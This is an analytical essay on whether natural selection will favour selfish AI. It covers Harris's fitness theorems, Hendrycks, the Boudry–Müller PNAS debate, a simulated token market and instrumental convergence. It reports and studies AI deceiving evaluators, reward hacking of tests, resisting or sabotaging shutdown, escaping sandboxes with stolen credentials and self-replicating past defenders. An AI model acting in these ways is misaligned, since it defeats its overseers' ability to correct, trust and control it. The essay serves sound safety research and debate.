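The binary tree is a favourable case because every program has a fitter successor. Harris shows that fitness need not rise in general and can fall to zero. If each program designs only one successor, which is half as fit, fitness tends towards zero, and selection cannot prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. If each program instead designs two successors, one with 90 per cent of its fitness and the other with 50 per cent, selection favours the fitter one, but fitness still falls towards zero.

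A guarantee about long-run fitness requires some condition on the successors that programs produce. Suppose every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. Harris shows that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is then at least η times f\*, the upper limit on program fitness. If η is 0.1 and f\* is 2, this lower bound is only 0.2. Average fitness may also fluctuate forever.

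His convergence theorem uses a stronger condition, which he calls *locking*. Every program must have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies of itself. If fitness is also bounded, average fitness converges to f\*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f\*.

The proof compares the growth of locked high performers with the growth of all other programs. With f\* = 2 and η = 0.1 again, a high performer is any program with fitness above 1.9. Eventually some program becomes a high performer and produces a locked copy, say with fitness 1.95, whose line then grows by a factor of 1.95 in every generation. An unlocked high performer loses at least a tenth of its successors to locked lines, so its contribution to the rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8.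 All other programs have fitness of 1.9 or less, so the rest of the population grows by a factor of at most 1.9. The locked high performers therefore grow faster than everything else combined and eventually take over.

The theorem does not specify how long "eventually" is, and it may be a long time. With growth factors of 1.95 and 1.9 per generation, the ratio increases only about 13-fold in 100 generations. Developers could change the rules many times before the result became visible.

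The condition also requires a form of self-copying, since each program must sometimes produce itself as its successor. People still decide how much computing power the copies receive, so the programs do not replicate without human involvement. Even so, the theorem does not apply to a model line in which every version differs from the last and no old version continues. A developer could instead meet the condition by saving each program and entering it again in every round. In the long run, locked copies make up almost the entire population, so hardly any of the programs still running design anything new.

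Harris shows that locking is sufficient for convergence, but his own binary tree shows that it is not necessary. No program in the tree copies itself, yet average fitness still approaches 2 because every branch with a wrong turn loses its share. A steady supply of better successors drives convergence there, as locked copies do in the theorem. Harris leaves open how much of the theorem's result would hold with weaker preservation or partial inheritance.

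The other assumption, that fitness has an upper limit, also matters. Without it, one extremely fit program can outgrow all the locked copies that came before it, even if most of its successors are useless. If 10 per cent of its successors are locked copies and 1 per cent are improvements, the other 89 per cent could have zero fitness, and this pattern could repeat indefinitely.

Harris calls his model extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions, respond to people or adjust how they design successors when the population changes. The tree also excludes merging two codebases or reusing part of an older system. AI developers already do both, and distillation lets a model inherit from a competitor's branch. Unlike developers today, people in the model have no influence over Q. The theorems are most relevant to a future in which developers have handed over design to AI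 systems but kept control of computing power.

### Deception and objective tests

Higher fitness benefits people only to the extent that they allocate computing power to programs that are really useful. Harris therefore considers a case where fitness is f = f_C + f_D, with f_C coming from genuine capability and f_D from misleading the people who evaluate the program. He assumes that any level of capability can occur with any level of deception, and that programs pass on the two traits independently.

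With locking and bounded fitness, the contributions of capability and deception to fitness both converge on their maximums. If capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, total fitness can approach its limit of 2 only if both contributions approach their limits. Even if deception could contribute at most 0.01, the theorem implies that its contribution would still converge on that maximum, although selection for it would be much slower.

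The result holds only if deception raises fitness. If evaluators catch deceptive programs and cut their computing power, deception lowers fitness, and by the same theorem selection favours programs that don't deceive or that evaluators cannot catch. The two traits must also be independent. If deceiving evaluators took effort away from a program's work, the fittest program might not deceive much.

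Harris suggests that people could reduce selection for deception by basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, rather than human judgement. He accepts that programs could still exploit flaws in the criteria, which AI researchers call reward hacking, but says this would not specifically promote deception of human evaluators.

His own proof implies that much of the problem would remain. If f_D is replaced with f_G, the fitness that a program gains by exploiting the test, the proof still holds under the same assumptions, so selection maximises both capability and exploitation of the test. A coding agent might, for example, write programs that recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without performing the task. Its score would be objective but would not measure what the developer wanted.

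Automated scoring can also reward something irrelevant without any cheating. When He's revisions lowered the accuracy of sound instructions, more than half the newly wrong answers failed because they ran past the length limit or used a format that the scorer did not accept. Allowing longer answers and other formats recovered about half the lost accuracy. Selection on the stricter score would have favoured models that kept to the format, including some that were no better at answering the questions.

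Developers can make such tests harder to exploit by using questions that neither the editing system nor the selection process has seen. In his second study, which used such questions, sound instructions had not improved on average after eight rounds of revision and selection, while instructions with a planted error had improved by 13 to 15 percentage points. But new questions do not help if the flaw is in the scoring program, because a trick that exploits that flaw works on any question.

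Someone also has to notice such flaws and fix them. If people inspect high-scoring programs and withdraw any that seem to be cheating, programs whose cheating looks like honest work will keep their computing power for longer. Human judgement then affects which programs reproduce again, which gives an advantage to programs that mislead people. A developer who left the test alone would avoid selecting for that kind of deception, but would leave every flaw in the test open to exploitation.

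## Who does the selecting, and which traits it favours

Premise 5 is that selection favours AI systems that preserve themselves at human expense. This does not follow from the other premises, because selection can spread any trait that leads to more copies or longer use. At present, people decide how many copies of a model to make and how long to run it. Whether the premise is true therefore depends on which traits they favour, intentionally or not, and on whether they keep making these decisions.

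### Hendrycks's case for selfish AI

Hendrycks describes a hypothetical in which competing companies give their AI agents goals along with limits, such as "don't break the law". Less scrupulous companies weaken the limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that agents with the weaker limit will generally do better, because they can do everything the stricter agents can, plus a few profitable things the stricter agents can't. Their owners gain an advantage, and other companies copy them.

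Competition also reduces human control in his story. Companies check an agent's work carefully at first, but checking costs money, and they are likely to stop after months without a correction. They then give the agent vaguer tasks and more power, such as access to bank accounts or authority over other AI systems. Companies that hold back lose business. Eventually the agents design their own successors, and people have little influence over what later agents are like. In his lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) concludes that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection", meaning that some systems will pursue things their makers do not want.

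These agents are selfish only in Hendrycks's broad sense of spreading their own information. One of his biological examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that infects an ant and makes it climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal swallows both. The fluke does this without intending to, because ancestors that happened to affect ants in this way left more offspring. In the same broad sense, he says that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly.

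This definition of selfishness is broad enough to include the washing machine, which spread across the world and put laundresses out of work. That breadth makes premise 5 easy to establish but not very alarming. The alarming traits are narrower, such as misleading the people in charge or resisting shutdown, and Hendrycks has to show that these in particular help a system spread.

On self-preservation, he says operators are more likely to remove an AI that is simple to deactivate than one that is tightly integrated into daily operations. This is plausible, and it requires no motive in either system. But his own history of web browsers includes a case that points the other way. Microsoft required Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented users from removing it. This gave the browser an advantage, but it still became slow and insecure compared with its rivals, people stopped using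 it, and Microsoft issued the final version in 2022.

Hendrycks also argues that the conditions that sustain altruism in nature, such as kinship and the exchange of favours, will rarely hold between people and much more capable AI systems. A system that does not need anything from people would not benefit from returning their favours. That seems right for systems that can keep themselves running. But while people do the copying, they are likely to make more copies of systems that help them, so the argument assumes that people have already lost much of their control.

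His best historical evidence is the shift towards less transparent AI systems. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could read. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a network learns from data or from its own play, because it performed better and could do more. In doing so, they gave up much of their ability to inspect how a system reaches its decisions. Competition favoured the less transparent systems, although hardly anyone wanted opacity for its own sake. Opacity makes selfish traits harder to notice and remove, though it is not itself a form of selfishness.

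### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that we can therefore draw conclusions about AI from lions and liver flukes. They explain why using Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of *Darwinian spaces*. Each dimension of such a space measures one way in which a population can be more or less like the standard case of natural selection. Each population is a point in the space, and populations far from the standard case may behave quite differently even though they satisfy the same minimal definition.

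| Dimension | Standard case | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of copying | High, with occasional errors | Exact for copied weights, much looser for models trained from scratch |
| Fitness landscape | Smooth, so that small changes usually have small effects | Uncertain, and developers often make large jumps |
| Source of success | Mostly the individual's own traits | Partly the maker's prices and sales force |
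| Route of inheritance | From one or two parents | Also sideways, as companies borrow from rivals |
| Origin of variation | Blind mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate changes |

Godfrey-Smith also includes reproductive specialisation, the division between cells that can start a new generation and cells that only build the body. Populations can be marginal cases of evolution by selection in many ways. Slime moulds lack a clear division between these cells, empires grow without definite acts of reproduction, and most computer viruses spread without mutating.

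Boudry and Friederich consider the last row of the table the most important. Blind selection can reach a new design only through intermediate forms that work well enough to survive. An engineer who understands a system, even imperfectly, can predict what a change will do and replace a whole component at once. The engineer can also reject a dangerous-looking design before anyone builds it. Animals inherited their drives from ancestors that survived and bred, without any such oversight.

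AI systems' differences from the standard case weaken the inference from animals to AI, but they do not show that AI systems will be safe. Bacteria are also unusual in passing genes sideways, which helps antibiotic resistance spread between species. Distillation could similarly spread a harmful behaviour between companies' models. Foresight also helps only with effects that somebody anticipates. In He's experiments on agents that edit their own code, deliberate changes fixed the failure that had prompted them no more often than chance would predict.

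### Dogs, pit bulls and chess computers

In their positive argument, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. When people decide which animals breed, selection favours the traits those people want. Most dog breeders want docility. According to Human Progress, people usually put down a dog that attacks a human, or at least prevent it from breeding. Breeders of pit bulls and rottweilers selected for aggression, but towards other animals rather than the owner. Intense competition to breed can therefore produce gentle or fierce animals, depending on what the breeder wants.

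Not all biologists define domestication by control over breeding. In *Response to: Towards a universal definition of 'domestication'*, Spengler and Oliveira (2026) accept that a critic is largely correct to say their definition effectively removes the distinction between domesticated species and those that merely live alongside people. House mice, for example, live alongside people but are not obedient. The comparison between AI and domestication is therefore reassuring only under the narrower definition, in which people control reproduction and use it to favour docility.

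In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that the comparison fails even on the narrower definition. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, they argue that breeders selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect people's ability to control them. A cow that gives more milk, for example, is no harder to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and people were able to control cows because they had more of it.

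In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay every human grandmaster but are no harder to control. He concludes that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire for self-preservation, which has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

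The example shows that some cognitive abilities can improve enormously without affecting control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so greater skill, like a higher milk yield, does not help it evade control. Developers of AI agents select for writing software, operating computers and persuading people, all of which could help a system evade its operator's control. As Boudry says, having an ability is different from being disposed to use it. His opponents could reply that greater ability makes a rare bad disposition more dangerous, so the same standard of breeding no longer provides the same safety.

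### What the breeder can see

In their July reply in PNAS, Müller and colleagues argue that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators will judge systems by their behaviour rather than by how they work inside. Behaviour in tests may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. Boudry agrees that this is probably true and carries some risk. He points out that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

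A developer who misjudges one model may put the same fault into every copy, so the mistake can spread much further than a dog breeder's, which spoils one litter. Suppose a model does something disastrous on average once in 100,000 uses. A developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. If customers then use the model 100 million times, they can expect about 1,000 disasters.

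Testing can also favour the faults it is meant to remove. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models populations of beliefs, each with an alignment signal (how well it does on a test) and a true value (the effect it will actually have). Repeated alignment testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in such a population, which geneticists call fixation. A simple calculation shows how this could begin. If 1 per cent of models have a habit that impresses evaluators but harms users, and evaluators keep those models 1.2 times as often as the rest, about half of all models have the habit after 25 rounds. Harris reached a similar result for programs that design their own successors.

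Boudry replies that deception has so far lowered a model's fitness, because AI companies retrain models when they notice it and select against it in later releases. He also cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition between companies has improved alignment, which rests on newer models' better scores on alignment tests. The companies' response to the deception they notice is evidence for domestication. The scores are weaker evidence, because models that had learned to impress evaluators would also score better. To distinguish better alignment from skill at impressing evaluators, developers would need a measure that had played no part in training or selection, such as records of harm in use or an inspection of the model's internal workings.

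Boudry also doubts that current models deceive in any biological sense. If the false eyes on a moth's wings fool predators, the moth's genes become more common, but a deployed model gains no such advantage from deceiving. He attributes its apparent lies to its tendency to continue a story as its training text suggests. This counts against the idea that deception has already evolved. It is less reassuring about the future, because selection can favour lies whatever first produced them, as long as models that produce them get more successors.

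### A market that charged for words

Breeders can also change a trait they are not selecting for. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, using populations of 20 AI agents. All the agents used the same language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, which involved multiplying five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from another. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer.

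The researchers set up two markets. One fined an agent 500 units for a wrong answer, so an agent had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time to break even. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged one unit for every token the agent wrote (a token is a word or part of a word), so an agent broke even at 100 tokens. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked a parent at random from the five most profitable survivors and had Claude reword the parent's prompt for the replacement agent, without telling Claude what the market rewarded. In a third condition, with no market, they replaced two agents at random in every round.

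| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens, although no rule penalised it. Claude solves the problems more reliably when it writes out the steps, and accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. The prompts that survived told the agent to be "a silent calculator" or not to write a single word. In eight of the ten runs with this market, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder.

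The changes under random replacement, averaged over ten runs, are not statistically significant, but they suggest that rewording alone may have made prompts more careful. If so, the two terms of the Price equation had opposite signs for accuracy in the token market, and the selection term was larger.

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory from one round to the next, so nobody was scheming. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the outcome, cheap agents that give useless answers, to selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense. It is also a clear case of breeding, because people wrote the rules that determined which prompts were copied.

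A real customer who could check the sums would soon stop paying for wrong ones, so the token market is most like work that nobody checks. The agents also did not come to resist replacement, and giving short answers does not make an agent harder to switch off. Selection for a useful trait would support premise 5 only if it also produced resistance to shutdown. For instance, a developer might favour agents that finish long tasks despite obstacles, and find that some of them treated an instruction to stop as another obstacle. The experiment makes such side effects more credible in general, but it does not show how common resistance to shutdown would be.

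### Breeders who compete

Boudry quotes another objection from the April paper, that the domestication argument assumes centralised control. Anyone can download and modify an open model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues think this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that domestication has normally worked this way. Thousands of farmers produced the crop varieties of the Middle Ages without a central programme, and often without meaning to. He adds that breeders with different tastes pull their lineages in different directions, which makes the lineages less likely to converge on one selfish type.

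Different tastes among breeders help stop a harmful trait from spreading only where the breeders disagree. Dog owners disagree about size and coat, but nearly all of them reject a dog that bites its owner. AI customers want many different things, but most of them also want low prices and finished work. A harmful trait that helped lower prices or finish work could spread through very different lineages. Pilgrim and colleagues warn of this, observing that most real systems charge for tokens or limit them.

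Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a model leaves its developer. The developer may select for docility, but a platform may then favour versions that hold users' attention or evade filters, and adversaries may favour versions that are better at attacking others. Boudry accepts this and compares it to the tobacco industry, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. He attributes such harm to human intentions, not blind evolution. That is a fair answer about who is to blame, but it does not make the trait less common or the product easier to give up. A service whose users cannot bear to lose it also has some protection from shutdown, even if it has no drive to survive.

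Competition can also change who the breeders are. Suppose a tenth of AI systems come from developers who accept more risk, and these developers' business grows 20 per cent faster each year than their cautious rivals'. After 12 years they supply half the systems, even if no developer has changed its standards. Hendrycks's argument depends on something like this shift, because otherwise cautious developers could go on breeding safe systems indefinitely. He accepts that unprecedented coordination between competitors could prevent the shift.

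Whether recklessness is profitable varies between industries. Boudry and Friederich look for parallels in aviation and nuclear energy, two risky technologies developed under commercial pressure. Passengers and regulators can see that an airliner has crashed, so an airline that neglects safety may lose more than it saves. Competition between AI companies should likewise discourage faults that customers notice and can trace to a model, but it has little effect on faults that appear only later or harm someone other than the customer.

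### The exchange in PNAS

The debate in PNAS is about how close AI has come to reproducing outside human control. Boudry treats the April paper's "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios as equivalent to domestication and going feral. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, published in Quillette in May 2026, he writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He made the argument more briefly in a PNAS commentary in July, published with the authors' reply.

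Müller and colleagues give Tierra as an example of an ecosystem in software. In this simulation, which its makers keep isolated from other computers, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there, as did parasites of parasites, so blind selection can produce selfish replicators out of code. The April paper also says that some current AI research is "edging closer" to such conditions, and names the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of self-editing coding agents that He studied. Boudry objects that its designers chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents have offspring. Boudry is right that this makes it a breeder scenario, although the designers have automated nearly every step.

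A further argument in the April paper is that control over reproduction, unless perfect, selects most strongly for traits that allow escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. For example, a million unauthorised copies of an AI system might include 1,000 that are unusually hard to detect. If each sweep by defenders removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the hard-to-detect ones, about 9,990 ordinary and 500 hard-to-detect copies remain after one sweep, about 100 and 250 after two, and about one and 125 after three. Boudry accepts this reasoning for AI systems that have already gone feral.

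The argument that imperfect control favours escape is less convincing for systems that people still breed. Human control over dogs has never been perfect, and strays have bred throughout history, yet dogs have not become steadily better at escaping. People gave most dogs food and shelter, which strays had to find for themselves. Similarly, a developer supplies a useful AI model with computing power, whereas an escaped copy would have to obtain its own. Imperfect control favours escape only if some variants can escape and then leave more copies outside than they would have left inside.

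Both sides agree that breeding differs fundamentally from uncontrolled evolution, and both support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and colleagues go further and recommend centralised human control over all AI reproduction. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control should be "absolute and complete". Taken literally, that would presumably end the free copying of open models.

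Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry most about what to do under uncertainty. They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society, policy should address the worst that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that caution can also cause harm. He blames opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. He allows that a narrower principle might apply to catastrophic and irreversible risks, so the dispute is partly about whether this risk is plausible enough to qualify.

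They also disagree about a comparison with COVID-19. The April paper raised the possibility that AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", after the city where the disease was first identified. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, while AI has been domesticated throughout its history. The authors replied that he had misread the comparison, which concerned a danger that people knew about in advance and could have regulated. In a letter published eight days after the reply, Rana and Singh point out that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

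### Ellen's claim about all code

The AI safety writer Remmelt Ellen makes a stronger claim than anyone in this exchange. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, he distinguishes evolution as an algorithm run on a computer from evolution in the physical world. He argues that a programmer can replace the algorithm with a better one, such as gradient descent, but nobody can replace the physical process, in which "whichever of that code ends up existing more is selected for". Even if a highly sophisticated AI wrote new code, that code and all other stored code would still be subject to selection.

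On this view, people cannot remove selection by controlling copying. Any effect that code or hardware has on its surroundings contributes to selection if it helps keep the code or hardware in existence, whether or not a person approved it. For example, a data format can make old software expensive to replace. The software then lasts longer because of an effect its buyers may never have considered, even though it doesn't copy itself or plan to survive.

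Ellen is right that selection in this broad sense never stops. But the claim about whichever code exists more is true by definition, so we can't infer from it which traits the code will have. Wheat has been under selection for as long as people have grown it, and farmers' control over sowing made it more useful to them. To establish premise 5, Ellen needs to show that some effects sustain AI systems, harm people, and build up faster than people correct them.

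Suppose that one AI system in a million has a harmful trait that gives it an advantage of 0.1 per cent per generation. With perfect inheritance, the trait takes about 14,000 generations to reach half the population. If developers remove it from 1 per cent of successors, it becomes rarer in every generation, because 1.001 × 0.99 is less than 1. To stop such a trait from spreading, developers only have to outweigh selection, not abolish it, and that may take little effort when selection is weak.

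This reply is weaker against Ellen's claim when developers cannot detect a trait, because they cannot then remove even 1 per cent of it. The time available to respond also depends on how long each generation lasts. 14,000 generations would take 14,000 years at one a year, but only about 19 months at one an hour. Ellen's claim is therefore most worrying for systems that rewrite themselves quickly and in ways that no one inspects, and much less so for a model that a developer replaces once a year and stores unchanged in between.

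### What a feral lineage would need

The opinion article *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve into humanity's successors. The article argues that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate completely without human intervention, and keep getting better at it. In practice, an escaped AI system would need somewhere to run and a continuing supply of computing power, and its copies would have to be able to copy themselves. For the lineage to adapt, the copies would also have to differ in ways that later copies inherited.

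Current systems have some of these abilities. Müller and colleagues cite a 2025 preprint in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and a 2026 preprint in which language models copied themselves without authorisation. Both results come from experiments and do not show that a lineage could last while defenders tried to remove it.

Whether a lineage of self-copying systems lasts depends on how many successful copies each system makes. If each copy makes three attempts to copy itself and 30 per cent succeed, it leaves 0.9 successors on average. A lineage that starts from one escaped system is then expected to total ten systems, including the first, before it dies out. If 40 per cent succeed, each copy leaves 1.2 successors on average, and the expected number in the twentieth generation is about 38. A modest improvement in ability, or a modest lapse in defence, could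 therefore turn a brief incident into a lasting problem.

A reader of Boudry's essay argued that an incident in July 2026 had already blurred the boundary between domesticated and feral AI. During a test of hacking ability, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to the reader, the agents stole credentials and used a swarm of short-lived computing environments to evade detection, which amounted to functional self-preservation and replication. On that description, the incident shows that agents can escape confinement and break into other systems, but not that they formed a self-sustaining lineage, which would have had to keep copying itself after OpenAI contained the original agents.

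Boudry thinks it plausible that someone will eventually release self-replicating AI, by accident or on purpose. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe, and he expects domesticated AI systems to help hunt down feral ones. But most computer viruses do not mutate, as he and Friederich noted in their discussion of Darwinian spaces. The record of containing them is therefore limited evidence about whether self-replicating AI that does evolve could be contained.

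He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. Feral AI would at first depend on data centres that people power and repair, so copies that destroyed those services would destroy themselves too. This is a reason to doubt that feral AI would cause human extinction in its early stages, though parasites do a great deal of harm to hosts that survive.

Another of Boudry's readers points out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. An escaped AI model would likewise start with whatever traits its developers had trained into it. Selection would then preserve its helpfulness only if helpful copies spread at least as well as the others, for instance because people were willing to host them.

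## Self-preservation that does not come from evolution

An AI system could resist shutdown even if it were the first one ever built. Suppose an AI agent is converting 100 files to a new format. After file 90, its operator orders it to stop, but the agent edits the script that would have ended its process and continues converting files. At least four things could explain this.

- Selection among systems: earlier agents that evaded shutdown lasted longer or left more copies than agents that complied, and this agent descends from them.
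- Reasoning from a goal: the agent has the goal of converting all 100 files, predicts that stopping will leave ten undone, and acts to prevent that.
- Imitation of human text: the model learned to write from the work of people, who mostly fear death and have produced many stories about computers that fight for their lives. It continues the scene as such a story would.
- Reinforcement during training: developers rewarded the model for finished tasks, and this strengthened whatever habits led to finished tasks, including a habit of working round interruptions.

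In artificial test scenarios in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with their own shutdown or replacement. Researchers disagree about why, and their four explanations predict different results when the test conditions change.

| Source | What to change | Result to expect if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| Selection among systems | Compare model lines in which resistance did and did not bring more copies or longer use | Resistance becomes more common over successive versions only where it brought more copies or longer use |
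| Reasoning from a goal | Tell the agent that another program will convert the last ten files | The agent stops resisting, because shutdown no longer threatens the goal |
| Imitation of human text | Keep the task the same but rewrite the scene, for example so that nobody in it dreads deletion | Resistance rises and falls with the story |
| Reinforcement during training | Train two copies of one model and reward only one of them for finishing despite interruptions | Only that copy resists, perhaps even when nothing is at stake |

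These tests can mislead because the sources of self-preservation can combine. Reinforcement might give a model a lasting goal, and the model might then reason that it should avoid shutdown to pursue that goal. Changing the story in a test may also give a reasoning agent relevant information, such as whether the shutdown is permanent.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example of how hard it is to distinguish imitation from planning. In one test, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4 to call itself Mary Brown and hire a worker on a website for odd jobs. The model told the worker that it needed help with a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, because it had a visual impairment. Many accounts on the web describe the trouble captchas cause people with poor sight, so this was a likely excuse for a character like Mary Brown to give. But the excuse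 also served the task, so the model could have reached it by reasoning from its goal.

Imitating humans need not lead to self-preservation. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* suggests that models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motives. Human writing also includes many examples of people who willingly hand over their work and leave.

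### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. One is self-protection, which a system can arrive at by reasoning from its goal. His usual example is a chess robot, which has a reason to avoid being turned off because it could no longer play chess.

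Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, replaced the chess with coffee. In Scientific American in 2016 he wrote that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, since it can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. The argument rests on five assumptions:

1. The system chooses actions by how well it expects them to achieve a goal.
2. Shutdown would lower the chance of achieving that goal.
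3. The system can predict this.
4. It has some way to make shutdown less likely, at a cost smaller than the gain.
5. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

If all five assumptions hold, the system will act to avoid shutdown. Instrumental convergence is the claim that they hold for a very wide range of goals, so robots built for chess, coffee or weather forecasts would all come to protect themselves. Omohundro expected trouble from harmless goals because of the fifth assumption. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he points out that a goal of winning chess games gives no negative weight to murder.

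The fourth assumption is a comparison of two expected values. Let the coffee be worth 1 to the robot, let p be the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and let c be the value the robot loses by preventing this. The robot can expect 1 − p if it does nothing and 1 − c if it disables the switch, so it disables the switch whenever c is less than p. In 2019 Russell described a case in which the robot has a button that disables the person who might switch it off. In this case c is 0, so the robot presses the button however small p is. He stressed that the robot has no hatred and no built-in survival instinct.

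Russell gave this example in a public argument with the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. The risk of retaliation raises c in the comparison above. If p is 1 per cent but pressing the button brings a 5 per cent risk of retaliation that stops the robot, the robot does better to leave the button alone. LeCun pointed out that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee.

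Both objections are correct for some robots. They are weaker if the system can avoid shutdown with little effort and without attracting attention, or if its goal is never finished, as with maximising a company's income. Russell replied that he had claimed his result only for the case he defined.

### Why the two arguments stand or fall separately

The comparison between p and c does not involve any other robot, so it would come out the same for the only robot ever built, with no copies, predecessors or history of extinctions. Omohundro (2016) writes in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that the drives "are not restricted to systems that have evolved".

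Refuting the evolutionary argument therefore does not refute instrumental convergence. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the Scientific American article by Zador and LeCun that started the 2019 debate, makes the optimists' argument that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to inherit animal instincts, but Russell's coffee robot disables its off switch without having any instincts. Comparing AI to domestic animals does not answer Russell either, unless people successfully breed systems to accept shutdown.

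Refuting instrumental convergence would likewise not refute the evolutionary argument. Even if no AI system ever pursued a goal beyond its next answer, a customer-service program that happened to crash the billing software whenever someone uninstalled it would tend to stay in use longer than competing programs. Selection could make such programs more common even though none of them can predict anything.

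Self-preservation that does not come from evolution could still lead to evolution. Omohundro notes that a system might copy itself to guard against destruction, and systems that did this would form a population on which selection could act.

### Whether intelligence brings motives

Boudry rejects instrumental convergence as well as the evolutionary argument. In Quillette, he says that instrumental convergence rests on "contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are coupled". Working out that shutdown would prevent something takes only cognition, but acting to stay on also requires a motive. Animals have lasting drives that they carry from one situation to another, while programs have narrow targets that depend on context, and Boudry thinks that using the word "goal" for both obscures this difference. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, published by Human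 Progress, he observes that no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate.

A defender can reply that the chess engine does not meet the third assumption, since it evaluates only board positions. An agent that reads its operator's email and runs commands on the operator's computer can represent its own shutdown, so the engine's indifference is weak evidence about how such an agent would behave. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it.

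In his reply, Hinton discusses cognition but assumes the motive. Omohundro tried to justify that assumption. In a talk published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he considered someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could pay for each trip to a preferred city and end up back at the start with less money. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would remove such inconsistencies and come to behave as if they maximised expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability.

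Even if that is right, it limits only how preferences fit together. A system can consistently prefer finishing the files to leaving them undone, and prefer obeying a stop order to either. Such a system accepts shutdown, and nobody can exploit it by leading it through a cycle of choices.

Boudry proposes giving AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are subject to further instructions, perhaps with a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the reward to zero. The goals would need careful wording, because "Win as many games as you can while you are running" still rewards a longer run. The penalty also works only if somebody notices the resistance. If accepting the risk of shutdown gives an average reward of 0.9 and undetected resistance gives 1, resistance has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of detection is below 10 per cent.

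LeCun thought safeguards were equally obvious, and compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. He mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as evidence for his own side, since the company had given a powerful system the wrong objective. The example supports both of them, since people do choose bad objectives, but Facebook could correct this one because its ranking software did nothing to stop the change.

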